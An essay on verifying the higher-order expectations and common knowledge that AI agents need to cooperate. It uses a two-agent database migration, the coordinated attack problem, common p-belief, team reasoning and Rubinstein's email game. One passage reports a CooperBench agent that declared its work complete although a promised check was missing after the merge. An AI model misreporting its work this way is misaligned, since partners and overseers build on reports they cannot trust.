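# Verifying the higher-order expectations behind cooperation among AI agents

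## What agents must expect of each other, and what there is to verify

Higher-order expectations are expectations about what someone else expects. A driver who pulls out at a junction expects the oncoming car to slow down, and she also expects its driver to expect her to pull out. Game theorists, logicians and philosophers have studied such expectations since the 1960s, mostly to explain how people act together without anyone giving orders. Developers now have a practical reason to study them, because they are putting AI agents to work alongside one another. These agents are software systems that choose their own actions, and most of them run on language models. Verification here means finding out whether an agent forms the right expectations about its partner and acts on them, ideally before much depends on the agent.

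### A migration that takes two

Take a company whose database sits in two halves, customer accounts and orders. Agent A runs the accounts and agent B runs the orders. Both halves use an old format, and a new one is ready. If both agents migrate at midnight, the company gets a better system. If only one migrates, the halves can no longer read each other, and the lone migrator spends the night restoring its half from backup. An agent that holds back keeps its old half running whatever the other does. Score the outcomes at 4 for each agent if both commit, 0 for an agent that commits alone, and 3 for an agent that holds back (A's score comes first in each cell):

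| | B commits | B holds back |
|---|---|---|
| A commits | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| A holds back | 3, 0 | 3, 3 |

The agents choose at the same time, and neither can see the other's choice. Let q be the probability A assigns to B committing. Committing has an expected payoff of 4q + 0(1 − q) = 4q, and holding back has a payoff of 3. So A should commit only if q is at least 0.75 (at exactly 0.75 the two options tie). An agent that thinks its partner is twice as likely to commit as not (q = 2/3) should still hold back. The threshold depends on the payoffs. If restoring from backup were easy enough that a lone migrator still scored 2, it would fall to 0.5.

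Game theorists call this structure a stag hunt. Hunters can catch a stag only by working together, but each can catch a hare alone. In the two-agent migration, committing together and holding back together are both equilibria, because neither agent gains by changing its choice alone. Both agents do better if they commit together, but holding back is safer for an agent that doubts the other will commit. *Be Careful Who You Trust* (2026) tests groups of language-model agents in a repeated stag hunt.

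Expectations can lead the agents to cooperate only because each prefers to migrate when its partner does. Suppose instead that an agent scored 5 by staying on the old format while its partner migrated. A would then have no reason to commit, even if it were certain that B would. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* (2001) recounts David Hume's example of two farmers with this problem. Each needs the other's help at harvest, but the farmer whose corn ripens first has nothing to gain by helping once his own is in. His neighbour expects this, so he doesn't help the first farmer.

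Coding agents already run into something close to the migration problem. *CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) gave pairs of agents two features to build in the same codebase, each working in its own copy. In one run, an agent promised to add a check at particular lines of a shared function and later reported the work complete. Its partner trusted the report and built on it. After the merge the check was missing, leaving the partner in the position of the agent that migrates alone.

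### Why it matters what B expects of A

A's decision depends on what it expects B to do. B faces the same decision and commits only if it assigns a probability of at least 0.75 to A committing. To predict what B will do, A therefore has to estimate what B expects of A, which is a second-order expectation. B's expectation of A depends in turn on what B thinks A expects of B, so A also needs a third-order expectation.

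Suppose A is willing to commit and has sent B a message saying it is ready to migrate at midnight. The channel sometimes drops messages, and A thinks there is a 0.6 probability that this one arrived. A assumes that if it arrived, B will expect A to commit and so will commit too, and that if it didn't, B will hold back. A therefore puts the probability that B commits at 0.6, which makes the expected value of committing 2.4, so A holds back.

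Suppose the message did arrive. B knows that A is willing, but also that A has had no reply. B can work out that A, still at 0.6, will hold back, so B holds back too, even though both agents want to migrate and know the plan. A holds back because it is unsure whether B expects it to commit, and B holds back because it knows A is unsure. A reply from B would remove A's doubt but leave B unsure whether the reply had arrived. Over a channel that can lose messages, no finite number of replies gives the two agents common knowledge of the plan.

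The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy carries the same reasoning to the fifth order for a couple who have lost each other in a department store and must each pick a floor to search. In practice the regress often stops much sooner, because it continues only while each agent's choice depends on what it expects of the other. If B were a scheduled script that migrates at midnight regardless of what A does, A would need only a first-order expectation about the script. If B had a long record of migrating on time, A would need little more than that.

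### Orders, mutual belief and common knowledge

In logical notation, B_A p means that agent A believes claim p. The large B is the belief operator, and the subscript names the agent. B_A B_B p then means that A believes that B believes p. An expectation is a belief about what an agent will do or what it believes, and its order is the number of belief operators in front of the claim. In the migration, A needs B_A (B commits), which is first order. If B reasons as A does, A also needs B_A B_B (A commits) and B_A B_B B_A (B commits). With these payoffs, believing a claim means assigning it a probability of at least 0.75.

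Published work does not always count orders the same way. *EnactToM* (Juneja, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a set of tasks for agents in a simulated house, gives a simple case. Agent A puts a bowl on a table and agent B must confirm it. B can confirm only what it has seen or heard from others, so the goal requires B to know that the bowl is there. If agent C must check that B knows, C has to reason about B's knowledge. The paper's definition calls C's reasoning first-order, because it counts learning a plain fact as order zero, but its summary table lists the same pattern as order 2. Comparing "second-order" results across benchmarks therefore requires looking at the tasks themselves.

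A claim is a mutual belief in a group when every member believes it, whatever they think the others believe. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of students who each know that the instructor will be late but suppose that nobody else does. Once one of them says so aloud, everyone knows that everyone knows, and so on. Second-level mutual belief means that everyone believes that everyone believes the claim, and each further level adds another "everyone believes that". A claim is common belief when it is mutually believed at every level. Common knowledge has the same structure with "knows" in place of "believes", and a claim that is common knowledge must also be true, since nobody can know a falsehood. The migration failed even though both agents knew that A was willing.

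David Lewis gave the first full philosophical analysis of common knowledge in 1969, and Robert Aumann gave a finite mathematical method for generating the whole hierarchy of knowledge about others' knowledge in 1976. Lewis's analysis was about reasons to believe, and he later called the term "common knowledge" unfortunate because nothing guarantees that the shared belief is true. His caution applies to AI agents, because an agent can be quite confident about a partner that has crashed.

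### Beliefs in a language-model agent

A language model is a neural network that has learned to continue text. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) defines an agentic model as a language model plus a harness, the code that builds its prompts, calls its tools and keeps track of its state. Two agents can run on the same model and still receive very different text, such as different system prompts, logs of past work and descriptions of their partners. Most of what an agent can know about its partner in a given interaction has to come from that text.

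A few words about its partner can change what a model acts as though it expects. In *LLMs Position Themselves as More Rational Than Humans*, Kim (2025) had 28 models play a game in which each player names a number from 0 to 100 and the closest to two thirds of the average wins. A guess near 0 makes sense only for a player who expects the others to guess very low too. The prompts differed in a phrase that described the opponents. For 21 of the models, the median guess fell from 20 against humans to 0 against other AI models. Kim takes this as a sign of self-awareness, but the results don't require so strong a claim.

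A model can form different expectations from the same prompt. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) had two models reason several times about the same case, and asked repeatedly for a probability after each passage of reasoning. Which passage the model had written accounted for about half of the variation in its answers. A test of the model in general may therefore miss what a particular running copy expects at a given moment.

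It is disputed whether any of this counts as "belief". In game theory, a player's belief is a probability distribution over whatever it cannot observe, such as an opponent's card or strategy. Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026), in *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, adopt that sense and warn that it need not match the philosopher's. Smolin and Wilder tested a more demanding version. They put 16 differently worded questions and decisions to each model on each of 500 cases in three areas, one of them a game of hidden roles, and asked whether a single number per case, read as a degree of belief, could predict answers they had held back. For the most capable models it ranked those answers correctly roughly 80 to 95% of the time, and for weak models much less often. They add that a sceptic could accept every result and still deny that the models believe anything. On this view, describing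 a system as having beliefs is useful because it helps predict what the system will do. Wilder notes in a separate essay that the description also needs some standard of rational behaviour, since sufficiently odd beliefs and preferences could explain any conduct. Such a description is enough for a developer who wants to know whether A will migrate. But the experiments covered only single decisions about yes-or-no facts, so it remains open how well the description holds for nested expectations about a partner.

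### Capacity, possession and use

Suppose A's developer wants some assurance before midnight. She might want to know whether A can form an expectation such as "B expects me to commit" (capacity), whether A holds that expectation about this B tonight (possession), or whether A's decision to migrate depends on it (use).

A can have the capacity but lack the expectation. For example, it may answer every test story about messages and partners correctly, then start work from a prompt that describes the accounts half and never mentions B. Mediratta, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Decentralized Multi-Agent Coordination and Communication in Shared Codebases*, tested a similar situation with pairs of coding requests that conflict in the same code. Using Claude Opus 4.8 throughout, one agent holding both requests satisfied them in 62% of cases, while two agents that did not know of each other did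 so in 16%. Only telling an agent that it had a peer made no significant difference, so ignorance of the partner's existence was at most part of the problem.

A can also hold the expectation and not use it. If asked at five to midnight, A may answer that B will almost certainly commit and expects A to do the same. A then holds back, because its prompt contains a general instruction to avoid risky changes and nothing leads it to use that answer when it chooses. Sobotka and colleagues found that models sometimes act against their own beliefs. On the harder half of their household tasks, Juneja and colleagues found that seven models answered on average 45% of direct questions about what their partners knew, while none completed any task in all three of its runs. The zero should be read with care, because it comes from their strictest measure and they generated those tasks largely from examples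 that current frontier models, including GPT-5.4 (one of the seven), had failed. Still, the tasks were feasible, since agents that received all the private information could solve them.

It is often hard to tell from outside which of these has failed. In another CooperBench run, agent A was told exactly where B would insert a piece of code, and proceeded as if that code would never exist. Perhaps A never turned B's message into an expectation, or perhaps it did and then ignored it. Van Duijn and colleagues list similar explanations for the gap between what models can say about other minds and what they do: the ability is missing, the model has it but does not use it unprompted, or the model represents the belief without connecting it to the choice of action. The remedy depends on the cause, since more practice at reasoning about beliefs will not help an agent whose prompt never mentions B.

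A successful migration also doesn't prove that any expectation was at work. *Position* (2024), a critique of how researchers test models' understanding of other minds, describes a trained model that adapted to its partners better than its predictions of them would suggest, and concludes that neither ability implies the other. An agent instructed to commit every night would look like a perfect partner as long as B kept turning up. The developer can distinguish it from an agent that uses its expectations by lowering the evidence for B's reliability from 0.9 to 0.6 and changing nothing else. With these payoffs, the agent that uses its expectations should now hold back.

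## How much mutual expectation cooperation requires

A and B held back from a migration that both wanted, and no number of replies over their channel would have given them common knowledge of the plan. Theorists disagree about whether they needed it. Computer scientists have proved that some kinds of coordination require the whole infinite hierarchy, in which each agent knows the plan, knows that the other knows it, and so on. Some philosophers doubt that anyone has ever had common knowledge, and point out that people coordinate all the time. Part of the disagreement is about what counts as success, since an agent that must never migrate alone needs far more mutual expectation than one that will migrate whenever the expected benefit justifies the risk.

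### Coordination that must never fail

The strictest requirement comes from the coordinated attack problem, which the computer scientist Jim Gray introduced in 1978. Two divisions of an army camp on separate hills above a valley where the enemy waits. They win if they attack together, but a division that attacks alone loses. The generals can communicate only through a messenger, who may get lost or captured, and neither will attack unless he is sure that the other will too. *Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment* (Halpern and Moses, 1990) explains that the generals can never attack, even on a night when every message gets through.

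Suppose two generals had a plan that led both to attack after some number of delivered messages and never left one attacking alone. Whoever sent the last message attacks without knowing whether it arrived, so he would also attack if the enemy had caught the messenger. The other general must then attack too, even without that message, so the message was unnecessary. The same argument removes each earlier message in turn, until the second general must attack without having heard of the attack.

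Halpern and Moses traced the failure to common knowledge. In their sense, a general knows a claim if it is true in every situation that would look the same to him, given how he started and the messages he has sent and received. Suppose both generals attack under a plan that never fails. General A acts only on what he has seen, so he attacks in every situation that looks the same to him. Since the plan never fails, B attacks in all of those situations too, so A knows that both are attacking. By the same reasoning, B knows this whenever both attack. Both attack in every situation A considers possible, so A also knows that B knows. The same argument applies at every further level, so whenever the generals attack, it is common knowledge that they are attacking.

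Messages cannot produce that common knowledge if the channel may lose them. If one general has the same evidence in two situations, a claim is common knowledge in both or in neither. The general who sent the last message to arrive has the same evidence whether or not it got through, so its arrival can't have made anything common knowledge. The same argument applies to each earlier message, so whatever is common knowledge at the end would also have been common knowledge if no message had arrived. In that case the generals would not have attacked, so under any plan that never leaves a general attacking alone, nobody attacks.

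Replacing A and B with more capable models would not help, so long as the channel could drop messages and one agent migrating alone had to be impossible. Halpern and Moses already assume that each party knows everything that follows from its evidence, however much computation it would take to work out.

Uncertainty about delivery times can prevent common knowledge even when every message arrives. Suppose a message takes either no time or exactly one second, and doesn't record when it was sent. One second after sending it, the sender knows that the receiver has it. The receiver can't tell how long it took, so she must wait a second after it arrives before she knows that the sender knows this. Because the message may have taken a second to arrive, the sender can be sure of the receiver's knowledge only two seconds after sending. Each further level of knowledge takes another second, so the agents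 never reach common knowledge. If they shared a clock and the message included its sending time, its content would become common knowledge after one second. But real systems always have some uncertainty about timing, and Halpern and Moses concluded that, strictly speaking, nothing new can become common knowledge in them.

Working databases manage without full common knowledge. When several sites commit the same transaction, they do so at slightly different moments, so their records briefly disagree. If the accounts and orders halves could tolerate a few seconds of mismatch, A and B would need only what Halpern and Moses call ε-common knowledge. This means that everyone comes to know the claim within some period of length ε, everyone comes to know that fact within such a period, and so on. It suits actions that must happen within ε of each other, and a broadcast produces it if it always reaches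 everyone within a known spread of time. But over a channel that can lose messages, no protocol can guarantee even that if one general attacks, the other will eventually attack.

The timing result implies that two people who shake hands on a deal do not have common knowledge of it, because each perceives the handshake at a slightly different instant. Gonczarowski and Moses (2024), in *Common Knowledge, Regained*, attribute this to the old definition, which requires everyone to gain the knowledge at the same moment. They tie the knowledge to events instead. A claim is common knowledge between a sender and a receiver if, when she sends the message, the sender knows that the receiver will know the claim when he receives it, that he will then know that she knew it when she sent it, and so on at every level. The contents of a note that a carrier pigeon takes seven to eight hours to deliver meet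 this definition, provided that pigeons always arrive.

Under the new definition, common knowledge again determines when coordination is possible. In one example, a general learns around noon whether conditions will suit an attack at sundown, and sends an emissary who is certain to arrive in one to two hours. Each general needs an hour to prepare, and neither has an accurate clock. Common knowledge in the old sense doesn't arise before sundown, but the first general can safely start preparing when she sends the emissary, and the second when the emissary arrives. For a large family of such games, if mistakes carry an infinite penalty, the generals can attack in equilibrium if and only if the new kind of common knowledge is available in time. The new definition deals only with delay. It requires that sending and receiving either both happen or both don't, so a channel that drops messages rules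 out the new kind of common knowledge too.

It can be hard to establish in advance whether a design gives its agents common knowledge. *Infinite games with finite knowledge gaps* (Berwanger and Mathew, 2014) studies games in which several players with partial views move through a finite set of states. No algorithm can decide, for every such game, whether the players ever reach common knowledge of the state within a chosen part of the game. But an algorithm can efficiently decide whether they regain that knowledge repeatedly in every possible play. If they do, an algorithm can also decide whether they have a joint strategy that always wins. This favours workflows that regularly restore common knowledge among agents, though the result covers finite-state models of a system and would not apply directly to a pair of language models.

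### Coordination as a good bet

Halpern and Moses mention in passing that the generals could have a protocol under which, if one attacks, the other very probably attacks too. *Approximating common knowledge with common beliefs* (Monderer and Samet, 1989) makes this idea precise with common p-belief. An event is p-evident if, whenever it happens, everyone believes with probability at least p that it has happened. A claim is common p-belief if some p-evident event has happened, and everyone believes the claim with probability at least p whenever that event happens. This definition is equivalent to an endless list in which everyone believes the claim with probability at least p, everyone believes with probability at least p that everyone does, and so on, but it spares the agents from working through the list one order at a time.

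In the migration, A thought there was a 0.6 probability that its message had arrived. Suppose instead that the channel delivers 95% of messages, and consider the event "A sent the message and B received it". When this happens, B is certain of it and A believes it with probability 0.95, so the event is 0.95-evident. If A plans to commit whenever it has sent the message, and B whenever it has received it, committing is worth 0.95 × 4 = 3.8 to A and 4 to B, more than the 3 each would get by holding back. The agents still can't reach common knowledge, because the channel still loses messages, and on about one in twenty of the nights when A sends the message, it migrates alone. Neither agent needs a reply, and adding automatic replies can even stop them from cooperating, as in Ariel Rubinstein's electronic mail game.

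A reports that the new format passed its tests, but the tests miss some faults, and migrating to a faulty format scores 0 even if both agents do it. Committing therefore succeeds only if the format is sound and the partner commits. If A assigns each of these a probability of at least p, the chance that at least one is false is at most 2(1 − p), so both are true with probability at least 2p − 1. Setting 2p − 1 equal to the threshold of 0.75 gives p = 0.875.

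Suppose the soundness of the format is common 0.875-belief, and each agent plans to commit whenever it believes with at least that probability that this is so. Common p-belief is p-evident, so each agent expects with probability at least 0.875 that its partner is in the same position and will commit. Committing is therefore at least as good as holding back. The 0.875 figure allows for the worst case, in which the two possible failures, an unsound format and a partner who doesn't commit, never coincide. If they were independent, 0.866 would be enough, and if they always occurred together, 0.75 would be.

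A developer who asks A about each order of belief in turn, and gets 0.9 every time, has not established common 0.9-belief. A might assign 0.9 to "B believes the format is sound" and 0.9 to "B believes that A believes it is sound" without assigning 0.9 to both being true at once, and this shortfall can accumulate over the orders. *Approximate Common Knowledge Revisited* (1996) contains a proof that, for any p below 1, some events pass every separate check at level p almost all the time and yet are never common r-belief for some r only just above a half.

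### Acting together and reasoning as a team

Philosophers of joint action instead ask what distinguishes A and B migrating together from A and B migrating at the same time. Michael Bratman gave an influential answer in 1993. In his account, A and B share an intention to migrate if each intends that they migrate, each intends that they do so because of both intentions and through subplans that "mesh", and all this is common knowledge between them. Subplans mesh when they fit together, so if A plans to write dates in one format, B must not plan to read them in another.

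Bratman does not tie his common knowledge condition to any one definition. But if it requires the full hierarchy of mutual knowledge, agents on an unreliable network could hardly ever form a new shared intention. Olle Blomberg argued in 2016 that accounts like Bratman's should drop the condition. Two reasons to keep it are that people who act together are jointly responsible for what they do, and that they treat each other as partners, not tools. Blomberg replies that neither of these depends on common knowledge.

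Suppose A writes its intention and plan in a shared file, and B reads the file and adjusts its own plan to fit, but A never learns that B has read it, so there is no common knowledge. If A trusts B to have read the file, and they migrate because of each other's intentions, it is hard to see what the hierarchy would add. The parts of Bratman's account about intentions and fitting plans have more obvious practical value. In the CooperBench run where a promised check was missing after the merge, one agent's work didn't match the plan the other had built on, and more layers of knowledge about each other's intentions would not have added the check.

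Natalie Gold and Robert Sugden raised a different objection in 2007. When A and B both hold back, each does so because it expects the other to, and both may know this. They are in equilibrium but are not cooperating. Gold and Sugden argued that the core of accounts like Bratman's would still count this as collective intention, and that the accounts exclude such cases only by adding further conditions. On their view, an intention is collective because of the reasoning that produced it. An agent that reasons as a member of a team asks "what should we do?" and then does its part. Sugden and Michael Bacharach developed this idea of team reasoning from the 1990s on.

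Suppose A and B can each migrate to one of two new formats. They score 4 each if both choose the first, 1 each if both choose the second, and 0 if they choose differently. If each agent asks only what to do given its expectation of the other, each concludes that it should match the other's choice. This doesn't settle which format to choose, even though the first seems obviously right, because both choosing the second is also an equilibrium. A team reasoner compares the pairs of choices, sees that both agents do better with the first format, and picks it.

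Team reasoning still requires expectations, because the partner might not reason in the same way. Sugden holds that an agent has reason to do its part only if it has assurance that the others endorse this way of reasoning and act on it. Bacharach expressed this assurance as a probability. Suppose that in the original migration each agent reasons as a team member with probability w and otherwise holds back. If the team's rule is "hold back", the two scores always add up to 6. If the rule is "commit", both agents commit with probability w² (total score 8), exactly one does with probability 2w(1 − w) (total 3), and neither does with probability (1 − w)² (total 6). The expected total is then 8w² − 6w + 6, which is more than 6 when w is above 0.75.

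The threshold is the same as before, but the probability, w, is now the chance that B reasons as a team member. A can estimate w from B's instructions or past conduct without first working out what B expects of A. Some of the regress comes back if the agents disagree about w. If B thinks that only 60% of agents like A are team reasoners, B will hold back, and A has to allow for that. Bacharach's calculation assumes that both agents take w for granted.

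Self-interested reasoning and team reasoning lead to different choices in the variant where an agent that stays behind while its partner migrates scores 5. A self-interested agent never commits in this variant. For the team, a lone migration now yields a total of 5, and the expected total under the rule "commit" becomes 4w² − 2w + 6. This is more than 6 when w is above 0.5, so a team reasoner with that much assurance commits.

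### Coordinating without common knowledge

The generals in Gray's problem seem absurdly cautious when they refuse to attack even after many messages. In experiments on close variants of the problem, many people choose the equivalent of attacking after a few messages. In *Two Paradoxes of Common Knowledge*, Lederman (2017) argues that rational generals need common belief in the attack only under a further assumption, most notably that they commonly believe each other to be rational, where being rational means attacking only if you believe the other will. He drops this assumption and builds models in which both generals are rational, believe each other to be rational up to any chosen finite order, and attack without common belief that they will.

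These models rely on doubt at some level of the hierarchy of expectations. Suppose the generals have never met, and each takes seriously the possibility that the other is a fanatic who would attack regardless. A rational general who expects to face a fanatic has good reason to attack. A general who expects to face that rational general then also has good reason to attack, and the same reasoning repeats until it applies to two generals who are both rational. This does not contradict Halpern and Moses's theorem, because their generals want a plan that cannot fail. Lederman disputes the stronger claim, which he finds in textbooks, that rational coordination in everyday life requires common knowledge.

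Lederman (2017) argues in *Uncommon Knowledge* that people may never have common knowledge of anything. Roman and Columba, two ideal reasoners on a game show, see a toy sailboat with a 100 cm mast, and then a real one with a 300 cm mast. If the second mast is taller and both press a button, each wins $1,000. If only one presses, that player pays $100. The second mast is obviously taller, but things look slightly different to different people. If the mast looks 300 cm tall to Roman, then for all he knows it looks 3% shorter, 291 cm, to Columba. If it did look 291 cm to her, then for all she would know, it looks about 282 cm to Roman. After 37 such steps the height is about 97 cm, less than the toy's. So although both know that the mast is taller than 100 cm, the chain of "everyone knows that everyone knows" this fails by the thirty-eighth order.

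They should press anyway. Roman only has to know that Columba will press, and he can know this from experience. When it is obvious which combination of actions is best for everyone, people tend to do their part. Lederman compares this to working an unfamiliar doorknob, which people can usually do even though nobody can say exactly which features of past doorknobs they are relying on.

He isn't satisfied with common p-belief as a fallback either, because he thinks the arguments for it rely on common certainty about something else. The migration example partly supports this, since both agents had to take the channel's 95% delivery rate for granted.

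Some critics reject the premise that things might always look slightly different to someone else. Thomason treats the general worry, that the conditions for common knowledge simply don't exist, as a form of scepticism that needs a philosophical answer more than a technical one. Bozdag and Roy (2025) accept that the iterated hierarchy fails in the sailboat case, even for ideal reasoners, but defend common knowledge in David Lewis's sense. For Lewis, a state of affairs such as the boat standing in plain view can give everyone reason to believe both that the mast is taller and that everyone else has the same evidence. Nagel's *Common knowledge and its limits* (2024) drops the iteration and treats common knowledge as a single state of mind that unites a group, reached through symmetrical signals such as eye contact.

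It isn't clear how well the sailboat argument carries over to software. Two agents that read the same notice receive exactly the same characters, so the chain can't be built from small differences in height. It can be built from other differences, though. One agent's harness may have cut or summarised a long log, and each agent may realise that this could have happened to the other. Lederman's positive account carries over more easily, since it needs only a record of what partners have done in similar situations. Such a record helps A much more with a partner it has worked with before than with a new one.

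### Which nested expectations a game calls on

Many tasks need a specific, finite number of orders of mutual expectation. Halpern and Moses use a puzzle in which k children get mud on their foreheads. Each child can see the others' foreheads but not her own. Their father announces that at least one of them is muddy, then repeatedly asks whether anyone can prove that she herself is muddy. If the children reason perfectly and answer at the same time, the muddy ones say no the first k − 1 times and yes the kth time.

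The announcement that at least one child is muddy adds knowledge even when two or more are muddy and everyone can already see mud. Suppose the muddy ones are Alice and Bob. Alice sees mud only on Bob, and for all she knows Bob sees none, so she doesn't know that he knows someone is muddy. The announcement supplies this second order of knowledge, and without it neither of them could work out that they are muddy. With k muddy children, solving the puzzle requires k orders of mutual knowledge.

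In *Uncommon Belief in Rationality*, Shi and Naumov (2024) trace which beliefs matter in a game. They draw a graph with an arrow from one agent to another if the first believes the second is rational. They then repeatedly delete the options a rational agent would never choose given its beliefs about the others. Their example is a small version of the two-thirds game that Kim gave to language models, with three agents, whole numbers from 1 to 10, and a target of two thirds of the average of the others' choices. The target can't exceed 6⅔, so a rational agent never picks more than 7. An agent that also believes the others are rational expects them to pick at most 7, so it picks at most 5. Second-order belief in rationality lowers the limit to 3, third-order to 2, and fourth-order to 1, the lowest number allowed, so higher orders change nothing.

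The answer changes with the agents' beliefs. Suppose the third agent is a child, and the other two, both adults, take her to be irrational. The adults can then rule out only the numbers above 5, which takes no more than second-order beliefs. If the child is in fact a genius and notices that the adults underestimate her, she can rule out everything above 3. If she wrongly assumes that they take her to be rational, and that everyone knows it, she picks 1. Her best choice depends on a second-order expectation, what the adults believe about her, and if she gets that wrong she can choose badly even though she is cleverer than they are.

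Shi and Naumov prove that in any game with finitely many options, the deletions stop after finitely many rounds. They also prove that if two agents' beliefs about rationality differ at any order, the agents would act differently in some game. So a developer can work out which nested beliefs about rationality matter for a particular game among agents with particular beliefs, but no finite list of these beliefs will cover every game.

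The method deletes no options in the migration, because each option is best if the partner also chooses it. A and B could have common belief in each other's rationality and still be unable to predict each other's choice. Each needs an expectation about the other's choice, which has to come from a signal, a track record or an assurance that the partner reasons about what is best for the team.

### What a developer should verify

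If a lone migration must never happen, the developer should examine the message channel before testing A's expectations, because even perfect reasoners would fail over an unreliable channel. She should check whether every message arrives, how late a message can be, and how long the two halves can tolerate a mismatch. If messages can go missing, she has to change the system, for instance by letting each half read both formats for a night.

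If she can accept an occasional failure, she needs an event that both agents will notice, such as the arrival of A's message, and a rough estimate of how often the format is sound and B commits after it. If she can measure how often both happen together, a frequency of 0.75 is enough. If she can only measure them separately, each frequency should be at least 0.875. She also has to check that A's estimates are close to these figures, because A will act on its own estimates.

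On Lederman's account, she should check whether A's prediction about B follows B's record on similar nights. If it does, she may not need to ask about higher orders. Under Bratman's conditions, without the one about common knowledge, she should compare the two agents' plans, which she can do before midnight, and look for steps that don't fit together. If the task depends on nested beliefs about rationality, as the two-thirds game does, she can work out in advance how many orders it uses and test those.

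To find out whether A reasons on behalf of the team, she can change the scores so that staying behind while the partner migrates is worth 5. An agent that cares only about its own score will then hold back, no matter what it expects of B. If A still commits, she can tell it that tonight's partner runs on an unfamiliar model with unknown instructions. A should then become less sure that its partner reasons the same way, and it should hold back if it puts that probability below 0.5.

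## Why checking a fixed number of orders can fail

Two agents can pass a check of any fixed number of orders and still fail to cooperate, as the economist Ariel Rubinstein showed with a game he published in 1989. Suppose a developer asks A and B whether the new format is sound, then whether the other agent knows this, then whether the other knows that they know, and so on for six orders. Even if both agents answer every question correctly, she can't conclude that they are certain enough of each other to migrate together, and the same is true however many orders she checks.

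### The electronic mail game

Rubinstein's game is a variant of the coordinated attack problem in which computers send the confirmations automatically. Strzalecki's *Depth of Reasoning and Higher Order Beliefs* (2014) gives it simple payoffs that also apply to the migration. An agent that holds back scores 0. If the new format is sound and both agents commit, each gains 1. An agent loses 2 if it commits alone or commits to an unsound format. An agent that knows the format is sound should therefore commit only if it thinks its partner is at least two-thirds likely to commit.

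The format is equally likely to be sound or unsound, and only A learns which. If it is sound, A's mail system sends B a message. B's system confirms receipt, A's system confirms the confirmation, and so on until a message goes missing. Each message has a 0.01 probability of going missing, and the agents cannot influence the exchange. When it stops, each agent sees how many messages its own system has sent, and then chooses. When the format is sound, an average of 99 messages arrive before one goes missing.

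If the format is unsound, A knows it and holds back. If B hears nothing, either the format is unsound (probability 0.5) or it is sound and A's message was lost (0.5 × 0.01 = 0.005). B therefore puts the probability that the format is unsound at 0.5/0.505, about 0.99, and holds back.

Now suppose A has sent one message and had no reply. Either the message was lost (probability 0.01), or it arrived and B's confirmation was lost (0.99 × 0.01 = 0.0099). So the probability that A's message was lost, given that A has had no reply, is 0.01/0.0199, or about 0.5025. If it was lost, B has heard nothing and holds back. Even if B were certain to commit otherwise, A's expected payoff from committing would be 0.4975 × 1 − 0.5025 × 2 = −0.5075, so A holds back too.

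B makes the same calculation if it has received one message and its confirmation has gone unanswered. It thinks its confirmation was probably lost, in which case A has had no reply and holds back. The argument repeats at every later stage, so both agents hold back however many confirmations arrive. After 99 messages, one agent knows that the format is sound, knows that its partner knows, and so on through 99 orders, yet neither migrates. If the format's soundness were common knowledge, migrating together would be an equilibrium.

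A more reliable channel doesn't solve the problem. Even if only one message in a million went missing, an agent with an unanswered message would still think that message was slightly more likely than not to have been lost. The problem comes from the replies. Without them, A would be 99% sure that its single message had arrived. Once A expects replies, one will eventually fail to come, and its absence is evidence that something went wrong.

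Strzalecki notes that the argument works only if the loss from committing alone is greater than the gain from committing together multiplied by the delivery rate, here 0.99. If a lone migrator lost only 0.5, A could commit after one unanswered message, provided that B commits on receiving it. A's expected payoff would be 0.4975 × 1 − 0.5025 × 0.5, or about 0.25.

Theorists have also studied other ways of exchanging messages. *Faulty Communication* extends Rubinstein's result to more realistic message timing and to groups of more than two that never all meet at once. In *Coordinated action in the Electronic Mail Game* (Binmore and Samuelson, 2001), the agents choose whether to send messages, and each message lowers the sender's payoff. In one equilibrium they send a single message and coordinate whenever it arrives, but in another they ignore messages. *Coordination in an email game without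 "almost common knowledge"* (2003) adds a mediator who informs both agents in the same way. Suppose the mediator sends each agent its own copy of the news, and each copy goes missing with probability 0.01. An agent that receives its copy assigns probability 0.99 to its partner having received one, so committing has an expected payoff of 0.97.

### Any reasonable action can become the only one

High-order doubt makes Rubinstein's agents hold back, but Weinstein and Yildiz show in *A Structure Theorem for Rationalizability with Application to Robust Predictions of Refinements* (2007) that it can also make agents bolder. In their version of the game, half of all messages go missing. If both agents commit to a sound format, each gains 0.4, but an agent that commits alone loses 0.6. An agent whose last message went unanswered thinks there is a 2/3 chance that the message was lost.

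If the alternative to a sound format is an unsound one, the agents hold back as before. Suppose instead that the alternative is that the old format is about to stop working, so that committing is the better choice whatever the partner does. If A learns this, it commits. If B hears nothing, it gives this state a probability of 2/3 and also commits. If A has sent one message and heard nothing back, it reasons that B probably heard nothing and will therefore commit. Committing is then worth at least 2/3 × 0.4 − 1/3 × 0.6, or about 0.07, to A, so A commits. The same reasoning applies at each later stage, so both agents commit after any number of messages.

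On a night when fifty messages have arrived, both pairs of agents know through about fifty orders that the format is sound, whichever alternative they started with. One pair is bound to hold back and the other is bound to commit, but a test of the first forty orders would give the same results for both.

Weinstein and Yildiz prove that this happens in games generally. Their theorem concerns an agent's hierarchy of beliefs, which consists of its probabilities for the possible payoffs, its probabilities for what its partner believes about them, and so on without end. An action is rationalizable for a hierarchy if it remains after repeatedly deleting actions that are not a best response to any belief the agent could still hold about what its partner will do. In the original migration, where everyone knows the payoffs, both committing and holding back are rationalizable.

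Roughly, the theorem is that if an agent's beliefs make several actions rationalizable, then for any one of those actions and any finite order, there are beliefs almost identical to the agent's up to that order that make only that action rationalizable. More exactly, let t be a belief hierarchy from a model with finitely many states and possible beliefs, and let S(t) be the set of actions rationalizable for t. For every action a in S(t), there is a sequence of hierarchies t₁, t₂, t₃, … such that S(tₘ) = {a} for every m and, for each order k, the kth-order beliefs of tₘ approach those of t as m grows.

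The proof moves the difference between hierarchies to higher and higher orders. Suppose committing is A's best response to a partner that commits with probability 0.9. One possible B is certain, perhaps wrongly, that the old format is about to stop working, so it will commit whatever A does. Another is certain that the new format is unsound, so it will hold back whatever A does. If A keeps its original beliefs about the format but thinks it faces the first B with probability 0.9 and the second with probability 0.1, its only reasonable choice is to commit. A's first-order beliefs are unchanged, and only its second-order beliefs are different. A partner that is certain it faces this A must also commit, and that partner's beliefs first change at the third order. Each further step moves the first change up one order.

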